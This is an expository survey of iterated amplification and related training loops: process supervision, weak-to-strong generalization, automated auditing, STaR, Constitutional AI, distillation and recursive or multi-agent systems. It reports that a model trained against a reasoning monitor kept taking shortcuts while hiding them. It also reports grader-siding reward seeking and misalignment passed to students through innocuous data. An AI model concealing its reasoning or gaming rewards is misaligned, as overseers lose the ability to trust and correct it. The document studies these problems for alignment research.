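If shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent as the features that suggest them, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of which the model did not mention in its reasoning, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Anyone relying on the written reasoning would have thought shortcuts were becoming less common. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Google gave this result as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

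The result is a warning about process supervision, but it isn't a fair test of Ought's version, which never trains the whole system on a final score. Google's run still rewarded the model for a shortcut that worked, while the penalty discouraged it from mentioning the shortcut. A system with no reward for the final result would have had less incentive to take the shortcut. Nobody has shown that such a system could perform as well as ordinary reasoning models, so in practice developers have to choose between grading the reasoning and being able to trust it as evidence.

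Uesato and colleagues had made a related point in 2022, that a model's written steps need not reflect the computation inside the network, especially where the model has an incentive to conceal its reasoning. Process supervision was meant to make written reasoning trustworthy by training it directly. Google and OpenAI now try to avoid training it, in order to preserve whatever honesty it has.

### Superalignment and the weak supervisor

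In July 2023, between the work on process supervision and the arrival of reasoning models, OpenAI announced its superalignment project. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led it. They gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI, and OpenAI promised them 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement.

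Their plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run many copies of it. The plan for training this researcher and checking its work included AI assistance for human evaluators, tools for searching a model's behavior and internal structure for problems, and deliberately misaligned models to test whether those tools worked. As with amplification, the hope was that each generation of AI would help people oversee the next. But the first automated researcher could be any model that was good enough at research and that people could check well enough. It did not have to be a tree of copies built up from a trusted person.

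The plan also raised a question that amplification had tried to avoid: what happens when the overseer really is weaker than the model? Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They could not supervise a superhuman model, so they used a small model as the supervisor and a large one as the student. The supervisor first learned a task from correct labels. It then labelled new examples, mistakes included, and the student trained on those labels. Finally, the team trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to see what it was capable of. They scored the student by the share of the gap that it recovered:

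(student − supervisor) / (large model with correct labels − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the large model trained on correct labels 90 percent, and the student 84 percent, the student has recovered 24 of the 30 points between the other two, or 80 percent of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would recover none of it.

Student models consistently did better than their supervisors. On language tasks with a GPT-2-level supervisor, GPT-4 typically recovered nearly 80 percent of the gap once the team added a training term that favored its own confident answers over labels that contradicted them. The large model had already learned most of what it needed, and the poor labels were enough to indicate which task to do.

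The method worked much less well on the task most relevant to alignment, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, where the student usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap. Burns and colleagues also described two ways their setup might be easier than the real problem. Future models may be very good at predicting human mistakes and could learn to reproduce them, whereas GPT-4 did not reproduce GPT-2's. Today's models were also trained on a great deal of text by people who can do the tasks, so the right answers may be easier to draw out than knowledge that no person has.

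The first of these is the human simulator from the ELK report. Weak-to-strong generalization is a bet that the honest answer is often the more natural one for a network to learn, and that researchers can find ways to make it more so. It keeps only amplification's goal of supervising a model more capable than its supervisor. The supervisor stays weak and gets no help, so success depends on how the student generalizes. Researchers can measure the result, which is an advantage over ELK's worst-case approach. But they need the right answers to do so, which means they can't tell whether a student has generalized well on a task where nobody has them.

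The superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. *Fortune* reported that the team never received the 20 percent it had been promised. Leike went to Anthropic to keep working on similar problems. So the plan ended because of a dispute about priorities, before anyone knew whether it would work. Weak-to-strong generalization survived as a research topic, partly because academics can study it with small public models.

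### Evaluation with AI help in 2025 and 2026

Assisted evaluation has spread furthest in safety testing. A model can behave well in thousands of conversations and badly in one, and no team of people can read enough transcripts to find the bad one. In July 2025 Anthropic described agents that investigate other models for hidden problems. In one exercise, researchers gave a model a secret objective for the agents to find. A single agent identified it in 13 percent of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 percent.

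That October Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one model simulates the users and software that a target model interacts with, and another scores the transcripts for signs of deception and other bad behavior. People write short descriptions of the situations to explore, then read the transcripts that the scoring model flags. Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 of these descriptions, and has used automated audits like this to assess its own new models.

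These systems divide the work much as an amplified overseer would. Each agent explores one situation or reads one transcript, and a person draws conclusions from reports on more material than anyone could read. But the agents are conventionally trained frontier models, and nobody has shown that they are trustworthy through a chain of earlier overseers, as the alignment induction required. If they share a blind spot with the model they are examining, the person reading their reports will probably miss the same problems. Developers can test for this by planting problems, as Anthropic did, but the test covers only problems they know how to plant.

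## The amplify-and-distill loop in AI self-improvement

Iterated amplification alternates between amplification and distillation during training. Developers have used this loop with great success to make AI systems more capable, though most replace the human judgment in Christiano's design with an automatic check.

### AlphaGo Zero as a model for alignment

DeepMind announced the Go program AlphaGo Zero on October 18, 2017. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* of a long-standing ambition to reach superhuman performance "with no human input". A day later Christiano posted *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, which described the program as a proof of concept for a promising alignment strategy.

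Given a board position, AlphaGo Zero's network predicts which move the program will finally choose and which player will win. Before each move, the program explores possible continuations with 1,600 steps of tree search. The first prediction directs the search to promising moves, and the second lets it judge positions without playing every game to the end. The search usually finds a better move than the network would have picked without searching. The network is then trained to predict the search's choice, which makes the next search stronger. In Christiano's terms, the search is the amplification step and the training is the distillation step.

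The loop interested Christiano because it needs only a way to improve the current policy, not a written reward function. If developers could find an improvement step that kept a model aligned, they could repeat it until the model was very capable. Christiano did not think tree search was such a step outside games, since a powerful search for whatever scores well will exploit any flaw in the score. He hoped that letting a well-intentioned model think longer might keep it aligned while improving it.

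Some readers objected that the comparison was about capability, not alignment. AlphaGo Zero's only measure of success is winning, and a term broad enough to include it didn't identify what would make a new system safe. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, tried to distinguish the two within Go. An aligned but weak program tries to win and fails, while a capable but misaligned one steers skillfully towards positions that a faulty network rates highly. AlphaGo Zero does a little of the latter whenever its network overrates a bad position, but further search shows that the position leads to defeat, and training corrects the rating. Search therefore improves both capability and alignment, while training, which only approximates the search, loses some of each. By this reasoning, distillation doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the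 next round of amplification restores what was lost.

The repair works in Go because every game has a winner, even when both players are bad, but a tree of questions about transit policy has no equivalent outcome. In the discussion under Christiano's post, one commenter accepted that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" than iterated amplification and more likely to be stable.

Another commenter thought that making distillation safe was the hardest part. The commenter gave a 3 percent chance that an aligned system built this way would take at most 1.1 times as long to develop as an unrestricted one, and a 60 percent chance that it would take at most 100 times as long. Christiano had been more hopeful in 2017, putting the chance that the basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art agents at "perhaps as high as 50%".

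### Expert iteration

AlphaGo Zero was one of two independent versions of the same algorithm. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called theirs expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. It runs as follows:

1. The apprentice, a neural network, plays against itself to generate positions.
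2. The expert, a tree search, chooses a move in each position.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict the expert's choices.
4. The new apprentice guides the search, which gives a stronger expert for the next round.

Anthony and colleagues wrote that the speed of learning depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice, and on how close the next apprentice comes to the expert. These correspond to the gain *a* and the loss *d* in iterated amplification, and the Hex experiments give a rough measure of both. A trained network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned to imitate, so distillation had lost almost nothing. When the same network guided the search, it beat the unguided search in 97 percent of games. With twice as many simulations, the unguided search won only 56 percent.

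Over many rounds, later apprentices comfortably beat experts from earlier in training. The finished program won 75.3 percent of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former tournament champion, when each ran 10,000 simulations per move, and 59.3 percent when MoHex ran 100,000.

AlphaGo Zero also had a safeguard that Anthony and colleagues found unnecessary. Before adopting a new expert, it played the new expert against the old one and kept the winner. Two plans for a city's transit system can't be compared this way, because there is no game to decide between them.

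### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, took the loop from board games to reasoning in ordinary language. STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, needs a set of questions with known answers and about ten worked examples. Each round has four steps:

1. The model reasons through every question in writing and gives an answer.
2. The program keeps the reasoning that led to a right answer.
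3. Where the model failed, the program shows it the right answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads there.
4. The original model trains on everything kept, without the hints, and the trained version starts the next round.

The hints matter because a model that learns only from its successes gets no help with the questions it fails. For example, one question is where you put your grapes just before checking out at a shop. If the model is told that the answer is "grocery cart", it can work backwards to a reason.

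Zelikman and colleagues tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on multiple-choice questions about everyday life (CommonsenseQA) and grade-school math problems (GSM8K).

| How GPT-J learned the task | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Training on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

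On the everyday questions, the resulting model nearly matched the 73 percent scored by a version of GPT-3 that was 30 times larger and trained on answers alone. On addition, the model without hints learned to add long numbers only after it could add slightly shorter ones, much as the 2018 amplification experiments progressed from σ² to σ⁴ to σ⁸. With hints, it learned several lengths at once.

But the check is weak because a guess on a five-choice question is right a fifth of the time, so bad reasoning gets into the training data. Zelikman and colleagues found that some of the answers they kept came with "reasoning" that only restated the question. Sampling more varied attempts made this worse because more of them reached the right answer by accident, and the model's written arithmetic eventually became meaningless. They left open the problem of filtering out bad reasoning. Hints are also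 risky because they train a model to justify an answer it was given as though it had found the answer itself.

The method also needs a model that can already reason a little, and it failed with GPT-2 even on arithmetic. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as its main iterative baseline, adds that rewarding accuracy alone often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

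### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

Questions about how a model should behave have no answer key. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* paper, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used written principles instead. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, such as a request for help getting into a neighbor's wifi. The model first agreed to help. It then used a principle to criticize its reply, writing that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy. Finally, it produced a new reply that declined the request.

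The model revised its reply to each of 182,831 prompts four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a model generated the rest. A pretrained model was then fine-tuned on the revised replies and on ordinary helpful ones.

In a second stage, this new model wrote pairs of replies, and another model chose the one that better fitted a principle. A preference model trained on these choices and on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Although people provided no labels for harm, crowdworkers preferred the resulting model to models trained on human labels of harm.

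The first stage comes close to the "think longer" step that Christiano had hoped for. With extra time, the model improves on its first reply, and the next model is trained to start with the improved version. But Bai and colleagues found that many of the critiques were inaccurate or exaggerated, and that large models did almost as well when they rewrote the reply without any critique. With too much reinforcement learning, the model also became harsh, or told people who had sent hostile prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The preference model scored those phrases highly, which is another case of Goodhart's law.

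Bai and colleagues said that AI supervision might keep working for more powerful systems if the supervisor's abilities grew with the model's and the supervisor stayed aligned. The alignment induction was supposed to secure both conditions. Their experiment couldn't test them because the improved model was never used as the critic for another round.

### Reasoning models and two kinds of distillation

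Distillation in Christiano's sense trains a model to answer at once, without the slow reasoning. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), at Meta, tried this with language models in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, whose title uses psychologists' terms for slow and fast thinking. They had a model answer questions using extra steps, kept the answers that repeated attempts agreed on, and trained the model to give those answers without the steps.

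One task was to join the last letters of several words. The model got 30 percent right when answering directly and 44.5 percent when it first rephrased the question. After distillation it got 98 percent right with no rephrasing. It could outperform its teacher because the filter had removed most of the teacher's mistakes. But the method failed on grade-school mathematics, where the model could not learn to skip the chain of thought. There, *d* was larger than *a*, so the loop could not have continued.

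The reasoning models that followed kept the chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek got from R1-Zero to R1. Taking a majority vote among many attempts raised R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME from 71 to 86.7 percent, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the same figure. Many copies together therefore did clearly better than one, as amplification requires. Zelikman and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that STaR could use such a vote instead of known answers to check the model's answers.

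R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

1. The base model learned from a few thousand long, readable solutions.
2. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and consistent use of one language.
3. The resulting model wrote many solutions. DeepSeek kept about 600,000 good ones, added about 200,000 examples of other work such as writing, and retrained the base model on all of them.
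4. A second round of reinforcement learning covered helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning.

The third stage is a round of STaR on a much larger scale. Other researchers were extending STaR at about the same time. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposes using a similar method to teach models general reasoning strategies.

DeepSeek then trained smaller models on R1's output. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), those built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and were trained on about 800,000 samples. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6 percent on the 2024 AIME. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that a model of that size scored only 47 percent when DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning to it directly. DeepSeek concluded that small models gain more from training on a strong reasoning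 model's output than from learning to reason through reinforcement learning.

This kind of distillation moves reasoning from a large model to a small one. The student takes less compute to run than R1, but it still writes out every step instead of reaching a conclusion more directly. Developers of reasoning models have largely accepted this slow system as the finished product, whereas iterated amplification used the slow system only to produce training data.

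### Extra checking that trains the next checker

A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, so DeepSeek needed a different check for *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). Experts graded a set of proofs as correct, flawed in small ways, or wrong. A verifier model learned to list the problems in a proof and predict the grade. The verifier could predict the right grade while inventing problems, so a second check tested whether the problems it listed were real. Another model then learned to write proofs that the verifier would accept and to assess its own work accurately.

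As the proofs improved, a single reading was no longer enough to grade them. DeepSeek therefore had the verifier review each difficult proof many times, and it checked every reported problem several times. If enough reviews found problems that the checks confirmed, the proof received a low grade. If none did, it counted as correct. DeepSeek used these grades to train the next verifier to reach in one reading a judgment that had previously taken many. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the human graders. With plenty of computation, the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition.

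Among systems built for capability, the closest to iterated amplification is one in which many copies of a model together make a judgment that one copy could not make reliably, and the next model learns from that judgment. But the copies mostly repeat the same job instead of dividing it into parts. Repetition removes random mistakes but not mistakes that every copy makes.

| System | What improves on the model alone | What checks the answer | Where human judgment enters |
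|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification, as proposed | A person with copies of the model | The person | Every round |
| Expert iteration and AlphaGo Zero | Tree search | The rules of the game | Nowhere in the loop |
| STaR | Written reasoning, with hints after failures | Known answers | Worked examples and the answer key |
| Constitutional AI | Revision of a first reply | A model applying principles | The principles, and ratings of helpfulness |
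| Distilling System 2 into System 1 | Extra reasoning steps | Agreement among attempts | The design of the steps |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Long reasoning and many attempts | Mostly known answers and software tests | Example solutions, and preferences in the last stage |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Repeated reviews of a proof | Agreement among checked reviews | Grades in the early rounds |

### Descent and rediscovery

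Few of these systems descend from Christiano's proposal. His first posts on the idea predate expert iteration, but Anthony and colleagues, who developed expert iteration, built on imitation learning and a psychological theory of fast and slow thinking, and cited none of his work. Christiano and colleagues called their method "very similar" to expert iteration. Zelikman and colleagues named expert iteration as an inspiration for STaR and did not cite amplification. Reasoning models therefore inherited the loop from work on games.

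The clearest descendant is OpenAI's book-summarizing system, which Wu and colleagues described as a form of iterated amplification. Constitutional AI is more closely related to amplification than STaR is. Dario Amodei co-wrote both the Constitutional AI paper and the 2018 amplification paper, and both methods aim to use AI to supervise AI. But Constitutional AI's training methods come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano also helped develop.

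The loop's success is poor evidence for Christiano's published plan. It confirms that a model can learn from a stronger system made of its own copies without drifting or stalling, which was uncertain in 2018. But Christiano's version differed from others in relying on a person to divide the questions and weigh the replies, and the systems that scaled best did not use a person for this.

### What a student inherits from its teacher

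The alignment induction assumes that distillation passes on a teacher's good intentions along with its skill. In February 2025, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* suggested studying what distillation does to a model's values and personality. That July, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), including Owain Evans, who had helped lead Ought's experiments, published a surprising result in *Subliminal Learning*.

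Researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. They then trained a student model on those numbers. When asked for its favorite animal, the student named the owl more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before training. In another experiment, they made the teacher misaligned by training it on insecure code and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers still became misaligned, and some of its answers endorsed violence.

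The effect generally appeared only when the student and teacher had started from the same model or very similar ones. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose both start with weights θ₀, and the teacher's extra training changes its weights by a small amount δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about *J*δ, where *J* describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*δ. The dot product of that movement with δ is |*J*δ|², which is never negative, so the step cannot move the student's weights against the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. Real training takes many steps, so this calculation does not guarantee the effect.

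Iterated amplification would usually meet the condition, because each new model learns from copies of a closely related model. This could help the induction, since a trustworthy teacher would pass on good traits even through mundane data. But a flaw could pass the same way, and an overseer would not find it even by reading every training example. STaR carries the same risk, because its teacher and student come from the same original model. DeepSeek's small Qwen and Llama students started from different weights than R1, so hidden transfer to them should be much weaker, although they could still copy anything R1 wrote openly.

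### Which traits spread

A trait can also spread because attempts that contain it pass the check more often. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 10 percent of its attempts, and 60 percent of those attempts pass, compared with 40 percent of honest ones. Then 14 percent of the passing attempts contain the shortcut. If the next model learns that mix and the process repeats, no single round changes the share much, but it reaches 46 percent after five rounds and 86 percent after ten.

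Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on December 3, 2026, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a general way to measure such pressures. Teun van der Weij wrote the paper with colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, including Buck Shlegeris, another co-author of the 2018 amplification paper. The method describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and they checked it on several training setups.

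The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Training reinforces a trick that helps with one kind of task only when that task comes up, but it can reinforce reasoning about reward on every task. In the model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start, and the variety needed grows roughly as a power of that initial rarity.

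Evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated their test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, but we can't tell from the replication whether that was the reason.

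*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) shows what can happen when nothing outside a model checks its rewards. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen model chose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer, with no criteria, and trained on those rewards for 600 steps. Zhong ran this 60 times with the same prompts in the same order, and all 60 models ended up somewhat different. Some claimed human feelings, some spoke as party loyalists, and others produced strings of hyphenated words or praised their own answers as worth "10/10". This was a toy experiment, and the loop had no amplification step that could have corrected an error.

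In the other loops, the check corrects only what it measures. Game results reveal bad evaluations and answer keys reveal wrong sums, but neither reveals what other goals the model has learned. So in these systems, each round of amplification repairs the damage to skill from the last round of distillation, as AlexMennen's condition requires, but nobody has shown that it also repairs damage to alignment.

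Much may then depend on the model that enters the loop. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores how a model's traits before heavy reinforcement learning affect the outcome, including "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which an early advantage tends to grow. These loops begin with a network trained to predict text, and its developers have to establish its intentions by testing, whereas Christiano could assume the good intentions of the person his induction began with.

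## Whether the agenda deserves revival

By 2026, developers were putting as many as a thousand copies of a language model to work on one problem, which is close to what Ought had tried to imitate with volunteers. Iterated amplification may therefore have come too early rather than failed. Someone raised this possibility in a forum post, *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?*, after reading a course write-up that seemed to treat the method as dead. The post got no replies. It accepted that Ought's disappointing results had made many people pessimistic about factored cognition, but noted that Ought had concentrated on subproblems that someone could finish quickly, which iterated amplification does not require.

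### The case for trying again

Ought's relay programmers had ten minutes each. Its film-review judges usually saw a single step of an argument, and even the deepest arguments averaged about four steps. Ought had little choice, because human labor is expensive, but the theory doesn't limit how long a copy may work on its piece. In a simplified version of the scheme, each round of amplification doubles the time a person has to think. If the first model gives the answers a person would reach in one day, then after ten rounds the target is what that person would conclude in 1,024 days, or nearly three years. Someone with a whole day can read the background, try an approach and abandon it, which the relay programmers had no time to do.

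Copies of a model are also cheap and identical, so developers would need to figure out only once how to divide the work well, as Shah had argued. Ought could not test this with volunteers, and the language models of 2022 were barely good enough for a fair test.

The problem that motivated iterated amplification remains. No one can check a city's transit plan against a known correct answer, so developers still have to train models for such work on ratings that may be wrong. A method that made the rater stronger as the model improved would be valuable, even if each round helped only a little.

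### What cheap copies don't change

Decomposition still has to compete with training a model end to end on the whole task. Ought had conceded that this usually performs better, and models have since improved mainly through such training. A model that can work for a day on part of a problem can often do the rest too.

Supporters who drop the small tasks to make the method more capable also weaken the argument that it is safe. Christiano's induction starts with a person, and Ought wanted each step to be small enough for a person to check. A copy that works alone for a day is the product of ordinary training, and nobody can easily check what it did. The tree can then be no more trustworthy than the model that does its tasks.

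The theoretical limits also remain. Better models don't rule out obfuscated arguments, and a larger tree of subquestions doesn't solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

### GPT-3 and nested arithmetic

EleutherAI, a research group known for its open language models, ran an early test of factored cognition with a model instead of people. It gave GPT-3 expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, which have to be solved from the innermost parentheses outward. An expression's depth is the number of layers of calculation that depend on one another. After ten worked examples, GPT-3 either gave the answer at once or wrote out each step.

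In a harder version, each function called simpler functions several times, so the number of calculations grew exponentially with depth. One call to GPT-3 listed the values needed, other calls found them, and another combined them.

| Depth | Nested sums, direct | Nested sums, in steps | Branching functions, direct | Branching functions, split up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 66.4% | 2.8% | 22.0% |
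| 2 | 4.4% | 39.5% | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 17.2% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Splitting the work multiplied accuracy by between four and eleven wherever the direct method scored above zero. Extra computation does not explain the gain, because padding the question with spaces to give GPT-3 more processing made its direct answers worse. But only the branching version resembles an amplification tree, and there GPT-3 failed almost every problem at depth 3. (The sample prompts that EleutherAI published for that version contain mistakes, such as listing the wrong values to look up. If the prompts in the experiment had the same mistakes, the scores are lower than they should be.)

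EleutherAI then tried word problems with five possible answers. GPT-3 got between 20.8 and 22.5 percent right, when guessing would have scored 20. EleutherAI suspected that the worked solutions left out the hard part, which was working out what to calculate. Later models solve problems like these easily, mostly because of ordinary training. A recurring difficulty for decomposition is that by the time someone has found a good way to split a task, a new model may be able to do it without splitting it.

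### A million moves without an error

Long tasks are hard because small error rates compound. A model that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time has about a 37 percent chance of finishing 1,000 steps without a mistake (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and practically no chance of finishing a million.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got past this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, reasoning models usually failed beyond five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves.

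Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. Each call received the rules, the previous move, the position of the disks and a strategy. It returned the next move and the new position, which went to the next call. The system collected answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded badly formatted answers and those longer than 750 tokens, because rambling answers are usually confused.

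Suppose each answer is right with probability *p* and, at worst, all the wrong answers agree. The right answer is then the first to get *k* votes ahead with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

For *p* = 0.999, this gives:

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong decision on one step | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps | Chance of finishing 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | 37% | practically none |
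| 2 votes | 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. A lead of three votes takes at least three calls per move, so the full solution took more than three million calls. But the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, *s*, so the total number of calls grows as *s* ln *s*. At this error rate, a task a thousand times longer needs the lead to be only one vote larger.

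Voting could in principle have made it workable to check arguments of about 150 steps, the length Ought hoped to reach eventually. If one judge who is right 90 percent of the time checked each step, a sound argument of that length would almost never pass every step. If several such judges voted on each step until one verdict was three votes ahead, the argument would pass about 81 percent of the time.

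That calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but some were not, even in the Tower of Hanoi. Move 10,241 took 18 votes. Each peg's disks were listed from bottom to top, but in the wrong answers the model read a list from the wrong end. It mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was actually disk 2, and so moved disk 13 onto disk 2. If most copies had misread the list this way, the wrong move would have won the vote. Voting also would not have helped Ought's judges when they all lacked the same context.

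Meyerson and colleagues' formulas also support the claim that pieces don't have to be tiny. If each step is right 99.9 percent of the time, having each call handle 100 moves would add only about 10 percent to the total cost. The cost would nearly triple at 1,000 moves per call and rise about 22,000-fold at 10,000. In practice a model's accuracy falls as its task gets longer, so these figures are optimistic. But they suggest that the right size for a piece depends on the model's reliability and should grow as models improve.

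The experiment tested only whether models can carry out a plan they are given. The prompt included a strategy that determined every move, and a few lines of ordinary code could solve the puzzle. Each call also got everything it needed in one short description, which is rarely possible for a piece of a policy question. Meyerson and colleagues chose the task for this reason, and said it was an open question whether some important problems can't be divided this way. In a smaller experiment, they let models choose how to divide the problem and vote on the division. That system got every five-digit multiplication right and 95 percent of six-digit ones.

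They also argued that extreme decomposition would be safer, because small models with narrow tasks are easier to audit and less able to collude. Ought made a similar argument about Elicit in 2022. Neither argument rules out the possibility that harmless parts combine into a harmful whole.

### Models that call themselves

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task*, people decided how to divide the work. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model decide. Their system stores a long text in a programming environment and shows the model only the text's length and beginning. The model writes code to search the text, split it and send pieces to other model calls, and the code stores their replies for later use. These calls go to an ordinary model if there is one level of recursion, but with more levels each call can divide its own piece further, much as a copy of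 the person can in HCH.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5, using the cheaper GPT-5 mini for the calls below it:

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Code but no further calls | One level of calls | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about a body of code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Combine facts from 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Classify the entries in a long list and add up the results | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
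| Find pairs of entries that fit a description | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

(The scores are out of 100. The documents were too long for GPT-5 to read directly.)

Recursion made a large difference only on the tasks in the last two rows, where the model has to interpret nearly every line. On the first two tasks, most of the gain came from searching the text with code. An ordinary coding agent that could do this scored 94 on the documents, slightly better than any recursive version.

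The cost was usually modest but unpredictable. On the task in the third row, an average run cost $0.43 with one level of calls, against $0.14 for GPT-5 alone. The typical recursive run was cheaper than a direct one, but a few runs got stuck and kept making calls, which raised the average.

Deeper trees can make a weaker model perform worse. When Zhang and colleagues allowed Qwen3-Coder one, two and three levels of further calls, its score on the questions about code fell from 66 with no further calls to 56, 54 and 44. In terms of the 2018 scheme, amplification reduced the model's performance. The model often made programming errors, and each extra level gave it more chances to make them.

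GPT-5.2 had a different problem on a set of long reasoning puzzles. It could solve many subproblems but chose the wrong ones, as Ought's participants had. Recursion raised its overall score from 38.7 to 50.6 percent, mostly through large gains in chess and logic, but its score fell from 26 to 5.6 percent in mathematics and from 40.4 to 11 percent in computer science. When the researchers added hints about how to divide the problems, mathematics rose to 32 percent, computer science to 46 percent and the overall score to 65.6 percent.

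Training may fix some of this. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate 1,000 recursive runs by the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder. Its scores on unrelated tasks improved by a median of 28 percent, and it ran more than three times faster. In the 2018 procedure, H′ learned to split questions in much the same way, but by imitating a person. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) examines models that learn to open a separate context for each subproblem and return only the answer. Neither project trains a model to give the combined answer without splitting the question, which is the other half of the loop.

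### Teams that check famous proofs

The largest experiments in dividing work among models have been in formal mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, written in the language Lean. The run took place in September and produced 29,500 intermediate theorems. In October Axiom Math, an AI company, did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the original proof as about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In November Anthropic proved Fermat's theorem again with a much larger team, as Martin (2026) describes in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*.

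| | Fermat, September | Classification, October | Fermat, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 24 days | 28.7 hours |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | 43.1 million | About 1.9 million |
| Who directed the work | One researcher | Axiom's staff | One of the agents |

Anthropic's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. For the September proof, the agents used a platform called Prove2Me, which keeps a graph linking each statement to the smaller ones that would prove it. Any agent could split a statement, and any other could look up which pieces were ready to work on. In November the agents had only general tools, including a shared database where they claimed tasks and left notes. One agent led and the other 999 helped. The November team used a third as many tokens as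 the September team.

These results weaken Wentworth's argument that large organizations of copies would work as badly as large bureaucracies. The early failures show he was right that coordination is hard even when nobody is playing politics, but a good system for tracking the work largely solved the problem, and a thousand agents could then cooperate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another like tools, with a definite input and output, but have trouble when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. Copies in an amplification tree are much more like tools than peers.

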